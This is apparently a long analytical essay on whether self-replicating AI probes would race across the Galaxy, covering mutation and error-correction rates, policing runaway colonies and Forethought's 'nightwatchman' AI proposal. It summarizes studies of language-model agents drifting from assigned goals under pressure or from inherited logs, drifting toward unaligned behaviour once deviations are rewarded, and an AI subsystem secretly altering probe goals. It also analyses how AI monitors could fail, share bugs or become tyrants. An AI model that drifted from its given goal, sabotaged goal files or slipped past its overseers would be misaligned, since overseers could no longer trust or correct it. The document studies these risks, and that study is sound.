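S is the selection differential, the difference between the average parent (counting each parent once per surviving offspring) and the average member of the population. The heritability, h², is the share of that difference that reappears in the offspring. It runs from 0 to 1, and the square is only a notational convention. R is the resulting change in the population's average from one generation to the next.

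Suppose colonies hold back an average of 10 per cent of their resources for uses other than launching probes, but the parents of the next generation held back 9.9 per cent. S is then −0.1 percentage points. If daughters copy their parents exactly, the next generation holds back 9.9 per cent. If they inherit half of any difference, it holds back 9.95 per cent. If they inherit none, it holds back 10 per cent, however strong the competition was. S is zero if the colonies are all alike, or if their differences don't affect how many daughters survive.

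### Copying errors

Living things get much of their variation from imperfect copying. Porubsky, Dashnow and colleagues (2025), in *Human de novo mutation rates from a four-generation pedigree reference*, studied the genomes of a 28-member family and estimate that each child has 98 to 206 new mutations. Other organisms make fewer copying errors. At the rates given in *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, only about one new *E. coli* cell in 1,200 has a single-letter change in the part of the genome where mutations matter. The table applies these rates to a lineage of probes that crosses the Galaxy in 1,220 generations, as in the worked example of Hanson's model.

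| If probes copied as carefully as | New mutations per copy | Mutations in one lineage after 1,220 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 98 to 206 | 120,000 to 250,000 |
| Thale cress | 0.29 | 350 |
| Fruit flies | 0.19 | 230 |
| Yeast | 0.0017 | 2 |
| *E. coli* | 0.00083 | 1 |

The human figure includes every kind of mutation across the whole genome, so it isn't strictly comparable with the others. Even the bacterium's record would not be good enough for an AI that wanted no variation at all, because each lineage would change about once on its way across the Galaxy, and among billions of lineages a few of those changes would probably make a probe spread faster.

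The review *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* (2026) describes the geneticist Michael Lynch's explanation for why organisms copy their DNA so inaccurately, even though most mutations that matter do harm. A gene that makes copying slightly less accurate does so little damage that in a small population chance outweighs its effect, and natural selection can't remove it. Lynch calls this limit on accuracy the drift barrier. It helps to explain why vertebrates have mutation rates per letter 100 to 1,000 times as high as those of single-celled organisms with huge populations. It can't be the whole explanation, because the yeast paper finds rates well above the barrier in every species it examined, and more than 3,000 times above it in yeast. An engineer faces no such barrier and can decide how many resources to devote to accuracy.

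Shulman argued on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium that a probe's computers can compare redundant copies and use error-correcting codes, which would make a meaningful mutation many orders of magnitude less likely than in life on Earth.

A new probe can check for copying errors with a checksum, a short number calculated from a file in such a way that changing a single bit gives an unrelated result. The probe recalculates the checksum of the file it received and compares it with the original's. A 256-bit checksum has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so a damaged file has a chance of about 10⁻⁷⁷ of matching by luck. If the AI sent a thousand probes to each of the 10²² stars in the reachable universe, it would make 10²⁵ copies. Even if every copy were damaged, the expected number to pass the check would be about 10⁻⁵².

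That number is a little misleading, because the checking machinery is much more likely to fail than the mathematics. If one copy in a million is damaged, and one checker in a million has a fault that makes it pass every copy, then about 10¹³ damaged copies would get through with one checker per probe. With three independent checkers, about ten would get through, and with six the expected number would be 10⁻¹⁷. But checkers that share a design flaw will all fail together, so adding more doesn't help.

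A computer can also correct its own faults as it works. The blog post *Increasingly bizarre typos?* cites a general result that if each component fails less often than some threshold, error correction can push the failure rate of the whole extremely close to zero with a moderate amount of extra work. Majority voting is a rough illustration. If a component is wrong one time in 100, the majority of three such components is wrong about three times in 10,000. The majority of three such trios is wrong about three times in 10 million, and the majority of three such groups of nine is wrong about twice in 10 trillion.

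Files also decay in storage, which matters on long flights. Suppose each stored bit has a chance of 1.5 in 100 billion of flipping on any given day. After a billion years the average bit would have flipped more than five times, and a single copy would be unreadable. If the probe instead keeps seven copies and resets every bit to the majority value once a day, it loses a bit only when four of its seven copies flip on the same day. The chance of losing any bit in an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) over a billion years is then about 5 in a trillion. If radiation in space flipped bits a thousand times as often, nine copies would bring the chance to 3 in 10 million. The probe would need power and spare parts the whole time, and its copies would have to fail independently.

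This need not slow the probe much. By Shulman's guess, seven copies of an instruction to create good lives later would take up about seven billionths of its storage. Some codes also need less space than plain repetition. Ellery proposes the Golay code, which adds 11 check bits to every 12 bits of data and can repair any three errors among the 23.

People who study evolution inside computers have to add copying errors to supply mutations, because a computer would normally copy programs without mistakes. In Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray created around 1990, and in the later Avida, small programs copy themselves and compete for processor time, and the experimenter sets the error rate. An AI that designs probes also controls the error rate, so a careful one would not have to accept the 1 per cent mutation rate in Chen and colleagues' model.

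### Worn tools

Codes protect a probe's files, but the probe also has to build machines accurately. *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* (Kowald 2016) compares probes with ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins. Ribosomes are partly made of proteins, so errors in one generation of ribosomes can cause errors in the next. If the ribosomes are accurate enough, their error rate settles at a steady level. Otherwise each generation is worse than the last until the cell can't make proteins at all, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Kowald thinks probes that build their own factories face the same danger, even if the data in their computers never changes.

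In Kowald's illustration, each copy works 5 per cent less well than its parent, and probes stop reproducing when they fall to 10 per cent of the original quality. Worse probes take longer to build their successors. The stars are 5 light-years apart and the probes fly at 1 per cent of light speed. They cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in 114,000, and they never get past 225 light-years, because copying fails after 45 generations. Kowald offers this as a reason we see no alien probes.

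Ellery replies that error-correcting codes can make copying as accurate as anyone likes. This works for the blueprint but not for the cutting tools, whose errors may either build up or fade over the generations. Kowald's illustration assumes that they build up. Suppose each generation of tools adds an error of 1 per cent and also inherits half of its parent's error. The total never goes above 2 per cent. If each generation instead inherits 1.1 times its parent's error, the total reaches 100 per cent after about 25 generations. Engineers have ways to keep the error from growing without limit, because they can measure against things that don't come from the parent. For example, the wavelength of light from a given atom is the same at every star. Machinists can also make flat plates without a flat plate to copy, by grinding three rough ones against each other in pairs.

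Kowald agrees that a probe could copy itself indefinitely, but argues that nobody would build one. Even aliens who had abolished ageing would probably live a few thousand years at most, so they would care about nearby stars and want results soon. Quality control takes time and extra machinery, so they would choose fast, slightly inaccurate probes. This is plausible for many builders, but it explains the empty sky only if it holds for all of them, and it doesn't fit an AI that can wait a million years for results.

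This kind of decay also would not produce locusts. A lineage that lost 4 per cent of its quality with each copy instead of 5 would last for 56 generations and reach about 280 light-years, and beyond 225 light-years it would be the only lineage left. Selection would therefore favour careful builders, though a race for speed would still select against any more care than the lineage needed to keep going.

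### Probes that learn

A checksum detects accidental changes, but it doesn't stop a probe from rewriting its own software on purpose. The probe will calculate a new checksum for the new version and copy that version perfectly.

Ellery suggests storing the probe's mind in a read-only form, so that it can't learn and therefore can't depart from its instructions. But Ellery also says in the same paper that a probe must adapt to very different star systems, and that adapting implies learning or evolving. A compromise would be to let each probe learn as much as it likes but build its daughters' minds from the read-only original. Colonies would then differ, perhaps a lot, but the heritability of those differences would be close to zero, because colonies wouldn't pass on their changes. But every colony would have to rediscover what its ancestors knew.

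Passing on the mining techniques and sealing only the goals would be better, if the two can be separated. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik doubts that they can. In human brains and societies, what looks like a goal comes from many competing parts, and no single part can be locked. Tomasik quotes Hanson, who says that small parts encoding values become harder to isolate in larger systems. Hanson allows that someone might build AIs whose values are small, modular and stored in many copies. Nobody knows yet which kind of mind would run a probe.

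If goals are mixed in with everything else, each redesign carries some risk of changing them. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Tomasik also quotes, argues that an AI which doesn't prove its changes correct is bound to go wrong over a billion of them, because each adds a chance of failure. A lineage that redesigned itself 1,000 times per generation for 1,220 generations would have a 99 per cent chance of avoiding any mistake only if each redesign had less than about a 1 in 120 million chance of going wrong. Tomasik thinks such proofs would be extremely difficult for AI systems like today's, which engineers train and often can't interpret.

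But the argument assumes that each version checks only the next one, so that small mistakes add up. A probe could instead keep the original mind in storage and wake it from time to time to ask whether it approves of what its successor is doing. A mistake would then last only until the next check. The original may, however, be much less capable than its successor and may not understand the successor's plans.

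Competition makes it harder for an AI to keep its probes alike. Other things being equal, a lineage whose daughter probes inherit every improvement will build its launchers sooner than one that starts from the same file each time. Tomasik notes that competing AIs may face pressure to improve quickly even at some cost to the stability of their goals. An AI with no competitors wouldn't face that pressure unless one branch of its own probes began to inherit improvements.

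### The same mind with different evidence

Two probes with identical software can still behave differently because they have seen different things. One might detect a faint exhaust trail that suggests rivals are close and build only launchers, while another sees no sign of rivals and expands more slowly. The difference need not last if each daughter probe surveys the sky for itself. But if parents pass on their conclusions, the belief that rivals are near becomes heritable, and because it makes colonies hurry, it would become common at the frontier whether or not it was true. Passing on raw observations instead would weaken this effect, though a daughter with its parent's records may well reach the same conclusion.

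Evidence could also change how a probe interprets its goal. For example, one of many probes built to create as much happiness as possible might come across an argument for a new kind of mind that seems to be twice as happy for the same energy. Even if the argument exploits a flaw that all the probes share, only the probe that comes across it would act on it, and its lineage would then fill star systems with something its designers would have considered worthless. *Increasingly bizarre typos?* makes a related point about error correction, that for fuzzy, human-like intelligence it is hard to define what counts as an error. A computer can check a file by comparing it with the original, but there is no original for a conclusion about something nobody had thought of before.

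The probe could ask other copies to review the argument, or work through it again from different starting points. These checks would catch mistakes caused by chance or by the order in which the probe considered things, but not a flaw that every copy shares.

### Differences built in at launch

An AI might want its probes to differ. If it sends a single design with a hidden weakness, say to a kind of dust that is rare near home, it could lose them all. Sending a dozen designs would guard against this, but it would also supply the inherited variation that selection needs. The thale cress in Williams and colleagues' experiment evolved from a similar mixture of types.

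If the designs differ in their engines or shielding but share the same goals, the race will change the average engine and leave the goals alone. If the AI also experiments with conduct, for example by telling some probes to leave an oasis after 50 years and others after 80, the frontier will fill with probes that follow whichever instruction spreads fastest. In a passage that Tomasik quotes, Hanson argues more generally that "influence drift" should occur even among AIs whose values are perfectly protected, since some of them will gain influence at the expense of others.

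Sabotage could also make the probes differ. A disgruntled engineer, or an AI subsystem with its own aims, could alter the goals in one launcher's file before the probes leave. Error correction would then preserve the altered goals as faithfully as it would have preserved the real ones. The saboteur wouldn't face the odds of 10⁻⁷⁷ either, since anyone who can replace the file can probably replace the checksum stored with it.

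### Goals that refer to "my colony"

The cases so far involve differences between the probes' files, but perfect copies can also end up as opponents if their goal refers to whoever holds it. For example, two probes might both have the goal "gather as much as possible for my colony". Their files are identical and every checksum passes, but "my colony" refers to a different place for each probe, so they want different things.

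In Wei Dai's contest for a galaxy, two copies that each want the most for their own colony burn half of what they own and finish with 1.5 galaxies between them. If they instead want the most for "the project launched from the Sun", each copy counts the other's gains as its own, so they burn almost nothing and finish with almost 2.

Even the selfish copies may have a reason to burn very little. Each knows that the other reasons the same way, so it can expect the other to burn as much as it does. They would then split the new galaxy evenly however much they burned, so the best choice is to burn almost nothing. Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality, and philosophers disagree about whether it is sound. It also works best when the copies are in identical situations, which colonies rarely will be. One may have landed a century earlier or have a richer asteroid belt,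 and neither can easily confirm across light-years that the other is still an exact copy.

The colonies waste these resources because they are rivals from the start, not because of selection. They all have the same character, so S is zero for any inherited trait and the frontier doesn't drift towards anything. The copies also wouldn't count as a single agency by Bostrom's definition, because "my" refers to something different in each copy's values.

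Designers who write an AI's goal explicitly could avoid the problem by naming a fixed thing in it. An AI that picked up its aims in training might be harder to fix. It may have learned to keep itself running, because that helps with almost any task, and each copy would apply that habit to itself.

### Goal drift in today's AI agents

Researchers have begun to measure whether existing AI agents keep to their goals over long tasks. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. The models then received news reports and emails that pushed them towards the opposite aim without ordering them to change their goal. A drift score of 0 meant the pressure did not change how an agent invested. An agent that put 80 per cent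 of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60 per cent with it scored 0.2.

All four models drifted. When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. Telling the agents that this was their "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (word fragments), about the length of a novel.

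Newer models did much better on the same test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran it on several models released by late 2025, giving them the more forceful instructions. Apart from the older GPT-4o-mini, which they included for comparison, every model showed essentially no drift over 30 simulated quarters.

Their next experiment is more relevant to probes. They let GPT-4o-mini run the fund for 30 quarters and drift, then gave its whole history and the original goal to another model. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, continued the drift and generally made it worse. Models that reason at length before acting resisted better, but some identified the right goal and still failed to act on it fully. In another variant, the agents first had to pursue a temporary goal. After the longer temporary phase, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned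 to its proper goal within ten quarters of taking over.

A model's own past could have the same effect. Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote its instructions to tell it to cut emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The version of Sonnet that reasons before it acts usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

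Two other papers studied agents that learn from experience. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that a set of language models never behaved unsafely in one test until they had access to a memory of past successes and failures. Some then relied on simple rules that had correlated with past success. In *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025), agents that behaved well after training moved towards unaligned behaviour as they learned which deviations were rewarded. In groups of agents, the deviant strategies spread by imitation.

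These results are only weak evidence about the probes of a mature AI. The goal in the investment tests was a few sentences of text, the researchers applied pressure on purpose, and the longest runs covered a few dozen decisions. Both papers on the fund tested models that companies have since replaced, and the improvement between 2025 and 2026 suggests that some of the drift was a weakness of early models. The agents also drifted towards whatever the messages or the history suggested, sometimes towards profit and sometimes away from it, which is different from a general pull towards growth. But a sound agent did pick up another agent's drift by reading its records, and a daughter colony that inherits its parent's logs would be exposed in the same way.

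### How much variation would matter

The breeder's equation gives a rough idea of how alike an AI's probes would have to be. If colonies share a stretch of frontier and keep the same pace, a colony that holds back 1 per cent of its resources launches 1 per cent fewer probes. The selection differential, S, is then minus the variance of the share held back, divided by the average share spent on probes. If colonies hold back 10 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, S is −0.0001/0.9, or about −0.011 percentage points per generation.

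Over 1,220 generations, that adds up to more than 13 points if daughters inherit everything and fresh differences keep appearing, which is enough to remove nearly all of the 10 per cent before the frontier has crossed the Galaxy. If daughters inherited only a hundredth of their parents' differences, the loss would be about 0.14 points. Cutting the standard deviation to a tenth of a point has the same effect, because S depends on its square. An AI could therefore tolerate small differences between its probes, or larger ones that daughters hardly inherit. If the differences are there only at the start, selection can at most favour the fastest of the original types, as happened with the thale cress.

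The equation leaves out changes that happen to every probe alike. If learning tends to push all the colonies in the same direction, the average will move even though S is zero, and keeping the probes identical would not prevent this. For example, colonies that spend their time on growth might all come to treat it as an end in itself.

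## Commitments made before launch and policing afterwards

Suppose a colony 100 light-years from home breaks an agreed speed limit and sends craft outward at 80 per cent of light speed. The news takes 100 years to reach home, and by then the craft are 180 light-years from home. If pursuers leave home that day at 90 per cent of light speed, they gain a tenth of a light-year every year, so the chase lasts 1,800 years and ends 1,620 light-years from home. Pursuers travelling at 81 per cent would need 18,000 years, and pursuers travelling at 80 per cent would never catch up.

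If the colony is D light-years away, and the runaways fly at v and the pursuers at u (both as fractions of light speed), the chase lasts D(1 + v)/(u − v) years. The difference in speed, u − v, matters most. Once everyone has the same technology, as Hanson assumes for the frontier, that difference is close to zero, so the chase is very long.

Police sent from home would struggle to catch runaway colonists, even though the colonists have to stop and build. In the worked example of Hanson's model, colonists stay 48 years for every 82 light-years they fly. With craft that fly at 80 per cent of light speed, a lineage of colonists would advance at an average of only 55 per cent, and pursuers that never stopped would catch it after about 440 years, some 390 light-years out. But in the same example only one craft in 2.7 survives each 10 light-years, so home would have to launch about 10¹⁷ pursuers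 for one to get that far. To avoid launching so many, the pursuers would have to stop and build too, and they would then be no faster than the colonists.

Pursuers who catch up with colonists may still fail to stop them, because defence dominance favours those who have already landed. Long-range weapons might take less effort than an invasion, but they would destroy the oasis without recovering its resources, and Hanson notes that a target can dodge a distant shot by moving unpredictably.

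A governor with a garrison would at least be present in the colony, but a commenter on *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* asked why a governor 25 light-years away would keep obeying when replacements and supplies would take generations to arrive. Neighbouring colonies may not help either. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that punishing a distant aggressor is difficult and takes a lot of resources, so each neighbour would rather strengthen its own defences.

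Past empires held together with message delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia, according to Kevin Kohler, whom Forethought cites. A message to the nearest star takes more than four years. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the philosopher Émile Torres, argues that delays of years or decades would be comparable to those of ancient empires, especially if people come to live much longer, and that only delays of millennia or more would cause trouble. But it gives no example of an empire that coped with a delay of decades.

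Policing should work early on, while technology at home is still improving quickly. If a ship leaves against orders at a tenth of light speed, and a century later home can build ships that fly at half light speed, the runaway is only 10 light-years away and a newer ship can catch it in 25 years. Hanson's crucial era begins when rival colonists can first escape, and ends when growth at home has slowed and enough colonists of different kinds are far enough away and moving fast enough. After that, Hanson writes, "the competition genie would be out of the bottle." Anyone who wants to prevent the race has to act before then, or send the rules along with the colonists.

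### Racing first and spending later

Carl Shulman's Eudaimonians, who spread as fast as the locusts and turn to welfare afterwards, need no police because their commitment is an instruction in each probe's software. On Reflective Disequilibrium, Shulman suggests that the instruction could specify what to do with the resources, or just require the probe to obey orders that travel behind the frontier. The second version gives people at home millions of years to decide what the resources are for, but anyone who forged the orders or took over the office that sends them could take control of all the resources.

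Hanson replied in the comments that the plan works only for colonists who compete as aggressively as everyone else and are patient enough to leave an oasis unused until it has fallen too far behind the frontier to matter. He said this takes "a lot of foresight and self-control". Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that patience.

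Shulman seems right about this. Nobody would expect 1,220 generations of people to live austerely so that the next could live well, but computers routinely wait for a condition to come true. The difficulty is that each probe has to judge for itself when its part of the race is over. A probe that stops racing too early loses oases to rivals, and one that stops too late wastes resources. If probes differ in when they stop and their copies inherit the difference, the frontier will fill with those that stop latest, including some that never stop. The plan therefore depends on copying the stopping rule as faithfully as the rest of the software.

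An instruction that a probe does not use for a billion years might also be lost. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* compares digital minds under competition to whales, which no longer have feet, and suggests that goals could become vestigial too. The comparison seems weak here, because feet would presumably slow a whale down, while by Shulman's estimate the instruction slows a probe by only about a trillionth. Selection against it would be very weak, so only copying errors could remove it.

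Another commenter on Shulman's post doubted that anyone would build such probes, since making strangers happy in a distant galaxy wouldn't benefit the builder. Shulman thought locusts would be harder to fund, because the first launch needs a huge mobilization of resources and few people would rally around a machine that only copies itself. A probe with a further purpose could offer its backers a defensive buffer, scientific information and some resources from nearby stars. This argument is persuasive if thousands of people have to agree to fund the launch, but much less so if one rich founder or one AI could fund it alone.

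Racing first also does nothing to reduce the resources that the race itself burns.

### One authority before anyone leaves

A singleton could prevent the waste by taxing or by allocating territory, both of which Bostrom lists among its powers over its domain. Either would change the race that causes the waste.

In Wei Dai's contest, two rivals each burn a quarter of a galaxy to win shares of Galaxy 2. If a singleton charged a tax of nine units for every unit burned, each one would use up ten units of a rival's resources, and each rival would burn only 0.025 of a galaxy. Each would still give up 0.25 in all, but 0.225 of that would go to the treasury, so total waste would fall from half a galaxy to a twentieth of one. Dividing Galaxy 2 in advance would work even better, because nobody would have a reason to hurry if the singleton could enforce the division.

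A singleton could use the same powers to steer evolution. Competition favours whatever leaves the most copies, whether or not anybody values it. In an extreme case that Assadi credits to Bostrom, digital minds lose the ability to have conscious experiences because it doesn't help them compete economically. A singleton could tax minds that had lost this ability, or forbid them to reproduce.

Assadi calls the alternative an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Three things could prevent it: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a defensive advantage so strong that each group can ignore its competitors. If an evolutionary future is certain without any of them, its probability is at least

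P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Assadi doesn't put numbers into the formula. Someone who gives the three conditions chances of 40, 30 and 50 per cent gets 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5, or at least 21 per cent. Getting the total below 1 per cent takes a chance of about 79 per cent for each condition, or near certainty about one of them. (Assadi would scale the result down for the chance that humanity goes extinct or loses control to AI first.)

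The third factor hardly belongs in the formula when it is applied to the colonization race, because easy defence protects an oasis that somebody already holds, and the race is for unclaimed oases. Without that factor, the same person should put the chance that neither a government nor an agreement restrains the race at 42 per cent.

Strong coordination is sometimes possible without a government. Assadi describes the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, who in the 1970s limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for the spots and then moved along by one each day, so that everyone got the good places in turn. The fishers monitored and enforced the system themselves.

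Colonists could draw lots for star systems too. But a fisher in Alanya could presumably see that someone was in the wrong spot and complain that evening, while a colony 50 light-years away would learn of a theft 50 years later. Assadi also mentions a proposal that countries signing environmental treaties leave large deposits, which they forfeit if they cheat. Forfeiting a deposit left at home would matter little to colonists who never intend to return.

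A world government would have to last. Assadi notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that even one that lasted a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth remains habitable. A million years would be enough for our own Galaxy, which the frontier in the worked example crosses in about 260,000 years, but the race for other galaxies would take billions of years.

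*Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* objects to central control itself. It argues that the greatest evils in history came from suppressing diversity and imposing uniformity, and it warns that a tyrant could usurp a singleton. That seems a serious worry about any authority strong enough to control every launch.

Its other argument, that advanced beings will have left natural selection behind, is less convincing. It says that minds in computers would have no genetic lottery and no biological urge to fill every niche, and it cites Hanson's 1998 paper as an example of misusing that idea. But it also argues that a being that wants only to make spaceships would easily beat one that wants only to make paperclips, leave more progeny, and fill the universe with its own values, which is frontier selection without genes.

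### Forbidding departure

A government that can't control distant colonies could refuse to have any. In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson expects our descendants to find this tempting. A strong world government might by then be managing population growth, economic competition and value drift, and independent colonies could undo all of it by letting their populations explode, changing their values, and outcompeting industries at home. Colonies would also lower the status of whoever runs the central government, which Hanson counts as a separate motive.

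Looser control would be hard to maintain. Colonists can't wait decades for approval of every decision, and they can't take part in government as equals without slowing everything down.

Hanson calls the deepest difficulty the single failure problem. One group that escapes and keeps expanding can cancel every success elsewhere, and the problem gets worse with more colonies, longer distances and better technology. A ban on settling beyond some manageable distance would keep the colonies few and close to home, though technology would still improve. The ban would have the same problem, because a single launch could break it. A commenter pointed out that thousands of people a year escape from North Korea, which has the strictest emigration controls of any country, and asked what kind of tyranny could reduce that number to zero forever. For a ban to have a 99 per cent chance of lasting a million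 years, the annual chance of an escape must stay below about one in 100 million.

A failed ban might be worse than no ban. The first colonists would be people who had defied the government to leave, and if defiance and haste go together, the people most determined to spread fast would start with no competitors. Hanson also says that a civilization that stayed home would be at a great disadvantage if it ever met an alien one that had expanded, though he expects that meeting in perhaps a billion years and doubts that anyone will care much about it now.

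Other writers want a delay, which a government could end once it was ready. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) quotes Torres's conclusion that "the longer the delay, the better", which Torres reaches out of fear of catastrophic wars between colonies. The philosopher Caleb Peppiatt, summarizing the book *The Case Against The Stars* (2026), writes that nobody should start anything effectively irreversible, such as launching von Neumann probes or founding independent colonies that can expand further, until someone has demonstrated robust constraints against suffering. This could still allow settling the solar system, because messages there take minutes or hours and a government could keep control.

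According to the reply to Torres, staying on Earth carries its own risk, because natural disasters would end humanity long before the planet became uninhabitable. This is a good argument against a permanent ban, but a much weaker one against a delay of a few thousand years, especially if people could live elsewhere in the solar system during that time.

### A nightwatchman on every probe

Sending police with the colonists avoids the problem of sending them afterwards. The space-governance supplement to *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, mentions in passing that every probe could carry a superintelligent AI to stop its colony from seizing resources that belong to others. In August 2026, Forethought developed this idea into a proposal. It calls the AI a nightwatchman, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for a state that only protects people and property.

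The nightwatchman would stay stronger than anyone else in the colony. It would watch heavy industry and any new superintelligent AI, because either could become a threat to it, and would audit how colonists use computing power. It would let no probe leave without a copy of itself on board, and would stop any launch that broke the rules against racing. It could also enforce contracts between star systems, where breaches would otherwise be hard to detect and harder to punish. Colonists would run everything else themselves.

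Forethought doesn't specify the rules against racing, but one kind would cap the resources a colony can burn on a launch. Rivals in Wei Dai's contest would be tempted to exceed the cap in secret. A nightwatchman in each colony would make that impossible, so both rivals could keep to the cap without being able to see each other.

Even if a cap held every craft to the same speed, lineages could still compete by launching sooner or sending more probes, and selection would favour whichever of these the rules did not limit. The supplement's idea of enforcing property rights seems stronger. If each system has an owner before anyone launches, and every nightwatchman stops probes from leaving for systems that belong to someone else, then arriving first brings no advantage.

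The nightwatchman has to be there from the start, because one sent later would have to catch up, and Forethought warns that rogue colonies might outrun or overpower it. Slow probes, or those that can't copy themselves, could safely leave without one, but nobody yet knows how capable a probe must be before it becomes dangerous. The proposal might therefore delay the first launch until people have agreed on the rules and understand the technology well.

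Forethought wants legitimate authorities to be able to change the rules afterwards, for instance by a vote. Updates could take a long time to arrive. In the worked example the frontier moves at 0.387 of light speed, so a message sent at light speed when the frontier is 10,000 light-years away would take about 16,300 years to reach it. Colonies at the frontier would remain under the old rules until then. Because the universe is expanding, the most distant colonies would eventually receive no messages. Forethought doesn't expect to need many updates, since most of the relevant science should be complete before anyone leaves.

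It is hard to decide how easy the rules should be to change, because someone will alter them for their own benefit if changing them is too easy, and a mistake could last for billions of years if it is too hard. Forethought says any final version should come only after careful reflection.

Forethought suggests that a nightwatchman could switch itself off once colonists had settled every reachable system, and ideally after cosmic expansion had carried the galaxies out of each other's reach. Racing would no longer matter by then, because nothing would be left to claim. Forethought adds that most lives might come after the switch-off, so even extensive surveillance before it would affect only a small fraction of them. But there would then be nobody to stop a colony that tortured its inhabitants.

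Until then, the surveillance might have to cover every large industrial site in every inhabited system. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman could enforce only its narrow code. A commenter on the forum copy of *A nightwatchman on every probe* preferred to practise before leaving the solar system, by giving everyone ten times their present resources, seeing what went wrong, and repeating. This would expose many bad rules without much loss, but it wouldn't test how the system would work with delays of thousands of years.

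### One failure, or the same failure everywhere

If each nightwatchman has a chance p of failing, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure among n systems is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The Milky Way has something like 100 billion stars, so n could be 10¹¹.

| Chance that any one nightwatchman fails | Expected failures in the Galaxy | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 100 | Practically certain |
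| 1 in 100 billion | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 in 10 trillion | 0.01 | 1% |

Here p covers the nightwatchman's whole time on duty, which could be very long. *What to do in a vulnerable universe* quotes Toby Ord's point that a galaxy with 100 billion settled systems goes through 100 billion centuries' worth of risk every century. If the nightwatchmen had to serve for a billion years, keeping the chance of any failure to 1 per cent would require a failure rate of about one in 10²⁰ per system per century. Forethought accepts a target of this kind and wants the expected number of failures, across all civilizations and the whole future, to be far below one.

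That standard fits vacuum decay, where one failure destroys everyone within reach. Racing allows a looser one. A colony that breaks out behind the frontier finds every oasis taken and defended, so a nightwatchman's failure there has little effect on the race. Failure is dangerous mainly during the few centuries when empty systems are still within reach.

Even a breakout at the frontier captures only part of the Galaxy. Suppose the law-abiding frontier moves at 50 per cent of light speed, the rogue lineage moves at 55, and the rogues break out when the frontier is halfway across. The rogues would gain ground sideways at about 23 per cent of light speed, according to the geometry Korolev and colleagues worked out for microbes. When the law-abiding frontier reached the far side, 100,000 years later, the rogues would hold a wedge about 46,000 light-years wide at its outer edge. That would be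 a serious loss, but most of the Galaxy would be unaffected. If a breakout took a tenth of the Galaxy on average, a failure rate of one in a trillion would mean losing about 1 per cent of it.

The formula assumes that nightwatchmen fail independently, but identical ones could share a bug and all fail at once. Each would already be the strongest power in its system. Forethought suggests varying the designs, but admits that more designs mean a higher chance that at least one is flawed.

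Suppose each design has a 1 per cent chance of a hidden flaw. With one design everywhere, there is a 1 per cent chance that every system is exposed. With ten designs spread evenly, the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 9.6 per cent, but a single flaw exposes only a tenth of the systems. A single design is safer against vacuum decay, because one flawed system is enough to cause the disaster. Ten designs are better against nightwatchmen turning into tyrants, because nine-tenths of the Galaxy would probably escape.

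Putting three designs on each probe, and requiring two of them to agree before the probe acts, would help with both. If the flaws were independent, the chance that two or more designs were flawed would be about 0.03 per cent. But three teams that learned engineering from the same textbooks might well make the same mistake.

Variety also brings back frontier selection. If some designs interpret the rules against racing slightly more loosely than others, their colonies will launch a little earlier or send a few more probes, and those designs will gradually fill the frontier, even if no nightwatchman malfunctions. Designers could reduce the risk by writing the rules in physical quantities, such as the mass and speed of each craft, which leave little to interpret.

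### What cheap defence changes

Defence dominance makes arriving first more valuable, and it protects rogue colonies from anyone who wants to stop them. Forethought notes that if a colony created astronomical suffering, the rest of the universe might be unable to stop it.

The difficulty of conquest also protects colonies that don't want to race. In Assadi's example, some hunter-gatherers on remote islands kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Colonists who leave the race, or who stay behind when their neighbours move on, could be just as secure without an ocean around them. Shulman's plan also depends on this, because if conquest were easy, the Eudaimonians could never stop racing without losing their galaxies to whoever kept building weapons.

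If attack instead required few resources, a police force that arrived late could still retake what the rogues had seized, as long as it had grown stronger than they had. But any other aggressor could seize territory in the same way, so colonies would have to devote much of their resources to weapons to survive.

The nightwatchman avoids part of this problem because it doesn't have to invade. It is in the colony from the first day, when the whole colony is one probe, and it can stay ahead of everyone else as the colony grows. Defence dominance then protects the colony from outsiders, whether or not the nightwatchman is working properly.

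### One AI or many founders

A single AI that controls every launch needs no treaty, because it has no rivals. It can expand as slowly as it likes, and the danger is that its own probes' goals diverge. A nightwatchman on each probe would also settle conflicts between copies that each want the most for their own colony, since it would hold them all to the same limit.

But if the nightwatchman is another copy of the same mind, it has the same weaknesses. An argument that persuades a colony that growth is good in itself might persuade its nightwatchman too. The AI would do better to build a much simpler checker that compares each launch against a list, without evaluating what the resources are for. Such a checker should also be easier to verify than a mind that reasons about values.

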